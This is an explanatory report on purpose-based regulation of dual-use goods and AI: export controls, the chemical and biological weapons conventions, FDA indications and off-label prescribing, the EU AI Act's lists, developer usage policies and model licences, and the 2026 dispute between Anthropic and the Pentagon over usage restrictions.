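The November rule significantly changes how the catch-all controls treat AI. Under the bureau's policy statement of May 2025, renting chips to a Chinese developer required a licence if the exporter knew that the resulting model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under the November rule, knowing who the customer is and how much computing power it will get is enough to trigger the requirement. The bureau no longer has to show a harmful purpose, which would be very hard to do for a model that does not exist yet. But a Chinese company training a model for hospitals needs the same licence as one working for the army.

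One exception still depends on purpose. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social network, do not need the licence because the bureau considers them less dangerous. But chips that train a recommender can also train a language model, so a data centre that relies on the exception needs a way to know what its customer is running.

The November rule also removed the list entry for model weights. The United States now controls weights mainly through the chips used to produce them, as in the Shanghai company's promise, and through the catch-all rules. Developers of the most capable closed models largely decide who may use them, and have their own access tiers.

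### Why algorithms, data and models fit the lists badly

Model weights would be awkward to control even if they had their own entry on a control list. Kolja Brockmann's 2026 analysis for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, looks at how the Wassenaar Arrangement's concepts apply to AI. Control lists mostly describe physical equipment and the related software and technology. They can cover software that was "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. They cover technology, which includes technical data, only if it is "required" for the item to reach the performance that put it on the list.

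Most basic machine-learning algorithms fail the "required" test because they are not specific to weapons. An algorithm that helps a missile recognise its target may also sort holiday photographs. Developers have also usually published such algorithms, and export controls generally exempt information in the public domain.

Training data is harder to classify. Raw images may have no obvious purpose until someone selects and labels them. If someone labels ten thousand aerial photographs by type of tank, the labels are good evidence of what the model is for. SIPRI suggests that exporters look for this kind of intention at each stage of development when they decide whether the controls apply to them. Many arms manufacturers build or commission their own datasets, which makes the link to a weapon easier to see.

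The approach works much less well for a general model that a customer buys off the shelf and puts into a military system, because nobody specially designed the model for that system. According to SIPRI, controls could not cover every transfer of such models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. Enforcement is also difficult because a model crosses a border as a file, so customs has no physical shipment to inspect, and some researchers who send one may not know that this makes them exporters.

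Catch-all controls avoid the problem of classification because they can apply to any software or data going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. For conventional weapons, however, SIPRI finds that states have not agreed which military uses of AI are unacceptable, so licensing officers have no common standard for refusing a licence. It proposes that governments name such uses, perhaps starting with fully autonomous weapons, and add sensitive technologies such as facial recognition to the control lists. Naming end uses seems more useful for general-purpose models, because a list entry for facial recognition would miss a general model that a buyer can adapt to recognise faces.

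### Chemicals that become weapons because of their purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses a similar problem. Chlorine purifies drinking water, but it was also the first gas armies used on a large scale in the First World War. Banning chlorine would have shut down much of the chemical industry, while banning only purpose-made nerve agents would have left chlorine available as a weapon.

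The drafters' answer was the general purpose criterion. Every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless somebody intends it for a purpose the treaty does not prohibit, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The same applies to precursors, the ingredients from which people make toxic chemicals. The treaty lists four groups of purposes that it does not prohibit:

- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful purposes
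- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

This is a permitted-purpose regime, but it handles new inventions better than most because its categories are broad enough to classify uses that nobody foresaw. The ban can cover a newly discovered poison even if it is on no list. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the treaty's lists of chemicals did not include it, but it was already a chemical weapon under the criterion. A new fertiliser is lawful from the start because "other peaceful purposes" covers it.

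The drawback is that people can argue about what a category means. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments disagreed for years over whether using such chemicals counted as "law enforcement". In 2021 the treaty's members voted that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system does not.

### How quantities and inspections support the list

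A government can claim a peaceful purpose for any chemical, so the Chemical Weapons Convention requires evidence. Member states declare their relevant chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors. The treaty's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine how closely the OPCW monitors them, but do not define what a chemical weapon is.

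| Chemicals | Example | When a plant must be declared | When it is open to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few peaceful uses | Sarin | Almost always, and a country may hold no more than one tonne in total | At every declared facility |
| Schedule 2: some commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, for inks and mustard gas | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Above ten times the declaration threshold |
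| Schedule 3: large commercial uses | Phosgene, for plastics and as a poison gas | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | Above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for some types | Above 200 tonnes a year |

Suppose a factory uses 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink. That exceeds the one-tonne declaration threshold for this chemical, so the government must declare the factory, and the OPCW can inspect it. Inspectors compare the declaration with the factory's records and equipment, and check that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present. If the ink it sold accounts for only five tonnes, the factory has to explain what happened to the other ten. Inspectors can't directly know what the manager intends, but they can check whether the stated purpose explains the amounts.

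Inspections have helped enforce the treaty. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members had declared. But members may not declare everything. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up a stockpile, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, declared or not, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

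### The same criterion without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses almost the same test. Its members may not develop, produce or hold biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. But the convention has no inspection system and no equivalent of the OPCW.

The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of employees, partly inside an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no inspectors had the right to visit the site. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

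Inspectors might have exposed a programme of that size, but biological weapons are harder to inspect for than chemical ones. A few bacteria in a vial can become a large stock within days, so a small quantity proves little about intentions. Much of the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. In AI, inspectors can count chips much as they weigh chemicals, but a model's weights are more like bacteria, because a single stolen copy is enough to make a thousand more.

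From 1995 the treaty's members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Members are still expected to report yearly on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many do not, and nobody checks the reports on site. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation.

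## Why does medicine approve products by indication but let doctors depart from it?

In the United States, a drug company may market a drug only for uses the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, but a doctor may prescribe it for almost anything. In 2002, for example, the FDA approved the liquid sedative Xyrem to treat sudden attacks of muscle weakness in people with narcolepsy. Its active ingredient is a form of GHB, which some people take at parties and criminals have used to sedate victims. A doctor who thinks Xyrem would help a patient with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, can prescribe it off-label, but a sales representative who recommended that use to the doctor risked a criminal conviction.

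### How a product gets an indication

To get an indication (an approved medical use), a company tests the drug on people, usually in three phases of trials, and sends the FDA the results. The agency decides whether well-controlled studies show that the drug works for the proposed use, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks for the intended patients. If so, it approves the drug and a label listing the condition, the dose and the warnings.

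A company that wants a second indication has to apply again, usually with new trials. Jazz Pharmaceuticals, which makes Xyrem, ran trials in fibromyalgia and applied for approval for that use, but the FDA rejected the application in 2010.

The FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) explains that a drug shown to be safe and effective for one use may not be for another. Suing companies afterwards would not be enough, because patients would already have taken the drug. Reviewing each use separately also gives companies a reason to run trials. If one approval let a company advertise every use, it could test the drug only for the condition that was cheapest to study.

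### How the law infers what a seller intends

The limit on companies depends on a product's "intended use", which the federal regulation 21 CFR 201.128 defines as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The FDA can infer this intent from what the company and its representatives say, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances in which they distribute it, so a seller cannot escape the rule just by denying the intent.

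When the FDA last amended the regulation (Federal Register, 2021), it cited a case about people who sold balloons of laughing gas in the car park of a rock concert. The balloons had no labels and the sellers made no medical claims, but the court said buyers could tell from the setting what the gas was for. The missing labels may have strengthened the evidence against the sellers.

For Xyrem, the reasoning would go like this:

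1. A sales representative tells doctors that Xyrem treats fibromyalgia.
2. The statement is evidence that the company intends the drug for fibromyalgia.
3. The labelling must give adequate directions for every intended use, and Xyrem's has none for fibromyalgia.
4. The drug is therefore "misbranded", and shipping it to another state is a crime.

A company usually knows from its own sales data that doctors prescribe its drug off-label, so under the 2021 amendment this knowledge alone is not enough to show that the company intends the unapproved use. Without that provision, a doctor's lawful prescription could help make the company criminally liable.

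### Why the limit stops at the doctor

Congress could have given the FDA sole authority over every additional use and bound medical professionals too, as FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* points out.

Limiting doctors to approved indications would have been hard on patients whom trials rarely include, such as pregnant women, and on people whose diseases have no approved treatment. It would also have given companies a veto over new uses, because the FDA normally adds an indication only when a company applies for one. Genentech sold Avastin for cancer and a related drug, Lucentis, for a common cause of blindness in old age. Eye doctors found that tiny doses of Avastin seemed to work too, at about $50 an injection instead of about $2,000. Genentech had little reason to seek approval for a cheap competitor to Lucentis. In 2011 a publicly funded trial with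 about 1,200 patients found that monthly injections of the two drugs improved sight about equally over a year, and off-label Avastin became a standard treatment.

A doctor can usually judge what a particular patient needs better than the FDA can, and usually has less to gain from a sale than the manufacturer. Doctors are also accountable, because a state board can take away their licence, an injured patient can sue, and an insurer can refuse to pay for a treatment that lacks evidence. The licence is also some evidence of purpose, since most people who prescribe drugs are trying to treat somebody.

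Congress has made a few exceptions to doctors' discretion. A doctor who supplies human growth hormone to a healthy bodybuilder, for example, can commit a federal crime. Another exception concerns devices that give electric shocks to stop people from injuring themselves or attacking others. The FDA banned them for that purpose in 2020, when a single centre in Massachusetts was still using them. A federal appeals court struck down the ban in 2021 because the agency had no power to ban a device for one use and leave it legal for others. Congress gave it that power in 2022. So the law gives sellers a list of permitted uses and lets doctors depart from it, except for a few uses that are prohibited because Congress or the FDA thinks the harm is clear.

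### How common off-label prescribing is, and how much harm it does

The best-known American estimate of off-label prescribing is now old. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) used a nationally representative survey from 2001 of which drugs doctors used for which diagnoses. For 160 common drugs, it checked each combination of drug and diagnosis against the FDA's approvals and the scientific literature. About 21% of use was off-label, and 73% of that had little or no scientific support, so about 15% of all use of these drugs was both unapproved and poorly supported. The off-label share varied a lot between drugs, and was 83% for gabapentin, an epilepsy drug that doctors often prescribe for pain.

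"Little or no support" means that good studies were missing, and some of these treatments may well have worked. But the finding weakens the argument that doctors mostly depart from the label because they know of better evidence. So does a national survey reported in American Medical News (2009), in which doctors correctly identified whether the FDA had approved a drug for a given use only about half the time. Some were presumably prescribing off-label without knowing it.

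*Trends in Off-Label Drug Use in Ambulatory Settings* (Hoon et al., 2019) found that American doctors ordered at least one off-label drug at about 18.5% of children's outpatient visits between 2006 and 2015.

The best evidence on harm comes from Canada. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale et al., 2016) followed about 46,000 patients of primary care clinics in Quebec, where an electronic record system required doctors to enter the reason for each prescription. This made off-label prescriptions much easier to identify than in a survey. Patients had 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 person-months on off-label drugs and 12.5 on drugs they took for an approved use. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk was 44% higher for off-label use overall and 54% higher for off-label use without strong evidence. When strong evidence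 supported the off-label use, the risk was not clearly different from that of approved use.

These patients weren't randomly assigned to treatments, so the off-label group may have been sicker in ways the records don't show. If the result holds, though, the danger comes mainly from weak evidence rather than the lack of approval.

Weak evidence can also look convincing. In the 1980s the FDA approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, for dangerous or troublesome irregular heartbeats. Doctors also gave them to heart attack survivors who had extra heartbeats but few or no symptoms. These patients were more likely than others to die suddenly, and the drugs suppressed the extra beats, so the treatment seemed sensible. Then a trial randomly assigned 1,498 such patients to one of the drugs or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on the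 placebo. No individual doctor could have discovered this harm from experience, because heart attack survivors sometimes die without the drugs too.

### The dispute over promotion

Companies that can profit from uses they never tested have a strong incentive to promote them. In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion, then the largest healthcare fraud settlement in US history, in a case that partly concerned the painkiller Bextra. According to the Justice Department, the company had promoted Bextra for uses and doses that the FDA had specifically declined to approve because of safety concerns. A Pfizer subsidiary pleaded guilty to a felony. The settlement also covered other drugs and alleged kickbacks to doctors, so only part of the money was for off-label promotion.

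The most important challenge to prosecutions for off-label promotion came from a case involving the drug Xyrem. Alfred Caronia, a sales representative for Orphan Medical (later part of Jazz), ran a programme in which a doctor, Peter Gleason, spoke to other doctors about the drug. According to Holland & Knight (2012), investigators had secret recordings of both men recommending it for off-label uses. Gleason and the company pleaded guilty. Caronia went to trial, and the jury convicted him of conspiring to introduce a misbranded drug into interstate commerce but acquitted him of misbranding itself.

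In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the conviction by two votes to one. The majority concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by prosecuting Caronia for his speech. Doctors could lawfully prescribe Xyrem off-label, so the majority saw little sense in keeping information about those uses from them. It suggested other ways to protect patients, including warnings, caps on off-label prescriptions, and a ban on off-label use where the danger was great enough. The caps and the ban would restrict doctors instead of sellers.

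Judge Livingston, who dissented, thought the ruling threatened the whole system of drug approval. Her argument about incentives is strong, because a company that can freely promote an untested use has much less reason to pay for a trial. The majority has the better argument about the value of accurate information to a doctor who has run out of approved treatments. But a true statement can still mislead, for example if a company mentions only the one favourable study out of five.

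The decision covers only approved drugs whose off-label use is lawful, and it binds only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. It also left open whether prosecutors could use promotional speech as evidence of a drug's intended use (vLex, *Second Circuit Invalidates Misbranding Conspiracy Conviction On First Amendment Grounds*, 2012).

The FDA's 2025 guidance is meant to separate information from promotion. A company could send doctors journal articles, clinical guidelines, textbook chapters or material from digital reference services about an unapproved use. The underlying studies would have to be scientifically sound, and the company would have to disclose what doctors need to judge their weaknesses. If the company followed the recommendations, the FDA would not treat the communication by itself as evidence of a new intended use. The company could also add its own presentation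 of the findings, but under further conditions, since no independent publisher has edited it. A representative who simply told doctors that Xyrem works for fibromyalgia would not meet the recommendations.

The FDA called this guidance final in January 2025, but in March 2026 its website still described the guidance as "not for current implementation". The agency was waiting for the White House budget office, which reviews federal paperwork, to decide on some of the recommendations, including the disclosures to doctors.

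### When the doctor is bound too

Xyrem is also a controlled drug, so doctors who prescribe it must follow a second set of rules. Federal law makes it a crime to distribute a controlled drug "except as authorized". A prescription is authorised only if the doctor writes it for a "legitimate medical purpose" and in the usual course of professional practice.

This permitted purpose is much broader than an indication. A doctor can prescribe Xyrem for fibromyalgia in a genuine attempt at treatment, but cannot sell prescriptions to people who want to get high. The extra rule exists because patients can abuse or resell such drugs, so a dishonest doctor can harm many people who never visit the clinic.

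The phrase is vague, which makes it hard to tell bad medicine from crime. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), two doctors challenged their convictions for unlawful prescribing. The U.S. Supreme Court held that once a doctor produces some evidence that a prescription was authorised, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the doctor knew it was unauthorised or intended it to be.

The government had proposed a test that was easier for prosecutors to meet, under which a doctor who had not made an objectively reasonable, good-faith effort to practise medicine properly would be guilty. The Court objected that guilt would then depend on the mental state of a hypothetical "reasonable" doctor instead of the defendant's own. It also worried that a vague rule with heavy penalties would deter honest doctors from providing lawful treatment.

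Suppose one doctor sells Xyrem prescriptions for cash in a car park without examining anyone, and another prescribes huge doses of it in the sincere but foolish belief that they cure back pain. A jury can convict the first because it can infer from the cash and the missing examinations that the doctor knew this was not medicine. Under *Ruan*, it must acquit the second unless prosecutors prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the belief was not sincere. But a state board can take away the second doctor's licence, and patients can sue, without proving any guilty knowledge.

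The government complained that the ruling would let bad doctors escape conviction by claiming to hold eccentric views. That will sometimes happen, but the more absurd the view, the less likely a jury is to believe that a trained doctor held it. Justice Alito would have required doctors to prove their own good faith. When the case went back, the lower court applied the stricter standard and threw out Ruan's convictions for unlawful distribution, but it upheld his conspiracy convictions, so he was not freed.

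### AI-enabled devices and general chatbots

The FDA also regulates medical AI by intended use, much as the EU's AI Act relies on an "intended purpose". The agency has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, most of them after the company showed that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through a separate review called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need full approval.

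DermaSensor, which the FDA authorised through De Novo in January 2024, shows how narrow an indication can be. The handheld device shines light on a mole and uses an algorithm to recommend either further investigation or monitoring. It is indicated for use by doctors who are not dermatologists, on moles that already look suspicious, in patients aged 40 or over. Doctors must not use it as the only basis for a diagnosis. In the main study, it flagged about 96% of skin cancers but also about four in five harmless spots. That many false alarms is tolerable only if a doctor reviews the result.

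A doctor may still use the device off-label on a 30-year-old patient. But this decision is harder to judge than off-label use of many drugs, because the doctor would need to know how well the algorithm performs on younger skin and might have no data on that.

Anyone can also photograph the same mole and ask a general chatbot whether it is cancer. The chatbot has no indication because its developer never applied for one. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Under the FDA's rules, such a disclaimer is relevant but not decisive, because the agency can also consider a product's design and the circumstances of its distribution.

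The proviso about a company's knowledge would not obviously protect a chatbot developer either. The version for devices, in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, covers only healthcare providers' use of products already lawfully marketed as medical devices. A general chatbot is not such a device, and the person with the mole is not a provider. So the FDA could cite a developer's knowledge that people rely on its chatbot for diagnosis as evidence of intended use. That would be a bold step, since people ask chatbots about everything, and the same reasoning might make a search engine a medical device.

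In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a framework with two scales, one for how independently a device acts and one for how serious a wrong output would be. A chatbot that told someone to ignore a melanoma, with no doctor involved, would score high on both. The Chamber, which represents developers among other businesses, supports the two scales but wants the FDA to leave out software that does not legally count as a device. That would exclude many general chatbots if their developers' disclaimers were enough to keep them from counting as devices.

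The paper drew hundreds of comments (Reuter 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for how these devices perform (Vaidya 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argue that developers are best placed to evaluate the devices. Their position is partly self-interested, but it is hard to justify blaming a doctor for an error the doctor could not have detected. However, developers who carry more of the liability would probably try to restrict what doctors can do with their products, which would reduce the discretion that off-label use depends on.

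Some legal experts also doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the United States, the FDA approves products and the states license doctors, but a system that examines patients and chooses their treatment is like both a product and a doctor.

In January 2026, Utah began a test that lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval each time. Unlike human doctors in the state, the system is limited to a list of about 190 common medicines, which excludes pain and ADHD drugs.

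## How do AI laws and usage policies prohibit harmful uses?

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates only the uses of AI that it lists. For example, a call centre may not use software to infer its employees' emotions from their voices, because Article 5 bans inferring emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It may use the same software on customers, but Annex III lists emotion recognition as high-risk, which carries many duties. If the software only transcribes calls, the Act imposes very few duties.

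### The AI Act's lists

Article 5 originally banned eight practices, including social scoring, manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, collecting faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, and predicting from someone's profile alone whether they will commit a crime. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as searching for a kidnapping victim. A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

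Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. A system in one of these areas is exempt from these duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts documents, but a system that profiles people is never exempt.

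In July 2026 an amending law, part of the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and added a ninth prohibition. The new prohibition covers AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

| Part of the Act | What it covers | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Prohibited practices | Ban | February 2025, and December 2026 for the new prohibition |
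| Annex III | High-risk uses in eight areas | Duties before and after sale | December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| Annex I | AI safety components in regulated products such as lifts | Similar duties | August 2028 (originally August 2027) |
| Article 50 | Chatbots, deepfakes and some other systems | Disclosure that AI is involved | August 2026, with some later deadlines |
| Chapter V | General-purpose models | Duties on the model's developer | August 2025 |

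In December 2026, the call centre is already banned from analysing its staff, but the high-risk duties for analysing its customers do not apply for another year. Until then, its main duties are to comply with data protection law and to tell customers that the system is in use.

These lists do not cover a request for an exploit, whether it comes from a thief or a hired security tester. Criminal law deals with the thief. The AI Act addresses the problem only through its separate rules for developers of general-purpose models.

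### Who decides what a system is for

The AI Act sorts most systems by their "intended purpose". Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

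The provider therefore declares the purpose, as a drug company does when it proposes an indication. Statements by its sales staff count too, so a cautious manual won't keep a system off the high-risk list if they promise something else. But the definition relies on what the provider has communicated, whereas the FDA can also infer intent from a product's design and the setting in which it is sold. The AI Act partly makes up for this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

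A buyer can also change an AI system's purpose. If an employer sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, Article 25 can make the employer the provider of a high-risk system. The employer then has to document and test the system without having seen its inner workings.

In its first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, the European Commission assumed that each system had a purpose its developer knew. That assumption did not fit general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022 while legislators were still negotiating. The law could not count every possible use of these models without classifying all of them as high-risk. But if it counted only declared uses, developers could declare none of the risky ones and leave the duties to their customers.

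The final Act regulates these models by capability. Their developers must document them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for such developers lists offensive hacking among the risks to assess. The Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules since August 2026.

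### What developers prohibited in 2024

The Act requires developers to include their acceptable use policy in the information they give other companies. This policy is a contract that tells users what they may not do with a model. But Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, points out that the Act does not require developers to enforce these policies or to prohibit any particular use. Developers therefore largely decide for themselves which uses to prohibit.

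Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in early 2024. Nineteen were American, and 12 released their main model's weights openly. He read each policy line by line and found 127 distinct prohibited uses. Disinformation and harassment were the most common, each in 26 policies, followed by privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children, each in 21. Only nine policies explicitly mentioned political content, eight medical advice and seven weapons.

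Anthropic's policy named 69 prohibited uses, Cohere's and OpenAI's 46 each, and the start-up Writer's 14. These counts reflect wording more than strictness, because Klyman counted a use only if the policy named it in nearly identical language. A ban on "anything illegal" therefore counted as one use, despite being very broad. The same method probably explains why bans on weapons seemed so rare. Klyman also found that some developers used their policies to keep out competitors, and that developers seldom disclosed how they enforced their policies.

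### Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies today

OpenAI's early approach was closer to a permitted-purpose regime. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company once reviewed developers' applications and kept a list of uses it would almost always approve. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval. On 9 November it dropped registration and began monitoring for violations instead. ChatGPT came out three weeks later, and reviewing every use in advance would soon have become impractical.

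Anthropic's revised *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026 and OpenAI's on 20 November. Both are mainly lists of prohibitions, but they differ on several subjects.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Prohibited without the system owner's authorisation | "Malicious or abusive cyber activity" prohibited |
| Election campaigns | Deception prohibited, such as fake endorsements | Political campaigning and lobbying prohibited |
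| Sexual content | Explicit content prohibited | Prohibited if it is non-consensual or involves minors |
| Police and intelligence work | Many uses prohibited, with separate contracts for some governments | Prohibited unless OpenAI approves |
| Training other models on outputs | Prohibited without permission | Prohibited if the new model is meant to replace OpenAI's |

OpenAI and Anthropic treat election campaigning differently. OpenAI bans campaign messaging produced at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, according to its *Political Campaigning Restrictions*. A school board candidate cannot use ChatGPT to mass-produce leaflets, even if every word is true. In November, Anthropic lifted its blanket ban on campaigns using Claude for personalised vote targeting, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. Anthropic's rule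 is better aimed at harm but harder to apply, because somebody has to decide whether a leaflet is misleading, while OpenAI only has to recognise that it is a campaign leaflet.

A small part of OpenAI's policy also limits users to permitted purposes. National security, intelligence and law enforcement uses need OpenAI's approval, which covers only the named partner, use and conditions.

Anthropic's policy has a middle layer that resembles Annex III. It lists 11 areas, including medical advice, credit, housing and hiring, in which a qualified person must review the model's recommendation and the person affected must know that AI was involved. These requirements already apply, unlike the EU's. The policy makes an exception for favorable decisions. Where the law allows, an insurer can let Claude approve a claim in full without human review, but a person must review a refusal or partial payment.

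Anthropic's safeguards also block some requests that the policy permits, so complying with the policy does not guarantee that Claude will help. According to the policy, a block alone does not indicate a violation.

### Licences for models that anyone can download

A developer that releases a model's weights cannot monitor how people use the model or close their accounts. Some developers therefore put the prohibitions in the licence, which is often called a Responsible AI License (RAIL). The licence for BLOOM, a language model that an international research group released in 2022, lets people use and modify the model but forbids certain uses, such as spreading verifiably false information to harm others. Anyone who shares a modified version must apply the same restrictions to it.

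*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) examined about 174,000 licensed model repositories on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The share using a RAIL licence rose from about 1% in September 2022 to 24%, or 41,700 repositories, by January 2024. Much of this growth came from the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose licence also covered the many variants made from it. The share is a weaker measure of influence than it seems, because RAIL models ranked only fourth by downloads, behind models under three kinds of licence that mostly don't restrict how models are used.

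McDuff and colleagues also compared 77 clauses from seven licences. Nearly all the clauses simply prohibited a use, and almost every licence covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. In interviews, four developers who had chosen such licences said they wanted to share their work openly but worried about what others would do with it. One had avoided editing an existing licence because users would struggle to tell the versions apart. McDuff and colleagues recommend standard clauses that developers can combine, with extra ones for fields such as medicine.

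### Whether a company can enforce its terms

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that American courts would enforce many of these terms. A copyright licence is permission to do something that the copyright owner could otherwise forbid. But a model's weights are only numbers and may be too functional for copyright to protect. Developers usually claim no copyright in the model's answers, and probably could not. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights or the answers, users do not need permission to use them, and breaking the licence does not infringe copyright.

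The developer could sue for breach of contract instead. The result may depend on the court, because federal copyright law can override a private contract that tries to create similar rights. In 1996 a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that barred a buyer from reselling telephone listings from a CD-ROM, although copyright did not protect the listings. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York threw out a contract claim against Google by the lyrics website Genius, whose terms forbade copying. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so a stranger who trains a competing model on answers that a user posted online has not breached the user's contract with the developer.

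Henderson and Lemley's most telling evidence is that AI companies had hardly tried to enforce their terms of use. When the two wrote, developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction over these terms. People had openly used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real women, which its licence seems to forbid, and no developer sued them. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the owners of websites that offered such images, but under public law.

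This matters less for a hosted model, because the company can close an account without going to court. It matters most for licences for downloadable weights, where a lawsuit is nearly the only remedy. A bank or hospital with a legal department will probably still obey a clause of doubtful enforceability rather than test it in court, but an anonymous maker of fake nudes will not. McDuff and colleagues defend licences on different grounds. They argue that legislation is slow and that a developer may know limits of its model that are hard to write into a general law. For example, it may know that its translation model is good enough for holiday menus but too error-prone for medical records.

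Henderson and Lemley would still prefer legislators to decide which uses are harmful. They think some terms should stay unenforceable, because companies use them to block competitors or deter researchers who test models in good faith. California's AI Transparency Act combines legislation with licence terms. It requires developers to include a licence term obliging others to keep the hidden labels that identify AI-generated content. A developer that learns someone has disabled the labels must revoke the licence within 96 hours, but may still have trouble enforcing the revocation.

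### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government refused to accept a list of prohibited uses from Anthropic, a private supplier. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 under a looser policy than ordinary customers get. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

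In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". This would also have been a harm-based prohibition, but the law alone would have defined the prohibited uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

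Anthropic excluded autonomous weapons because it considered Claude too unreliable for a use where a mistake could kill people. It also excluded surveillance, arguing that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended.

The government's main reason was that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the military operates, and that no supplier should have a veto. It also claimed that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officials called in real time, which would work poorly in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over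 lawful uses.

The government has a strong case that it should make military decisions. But a developer knows a good deal about how reliable its model is, and it can say the model isn't ready for a use without taking over the government's job. Excluding surveillance is more of a political judgement. Ideally Congress would make it, though it is hard to blame a company for declining to help with surveillance until then.

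The restrictions were also weaker than the word "veto" suggests. The court found that they existed only as written terms. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

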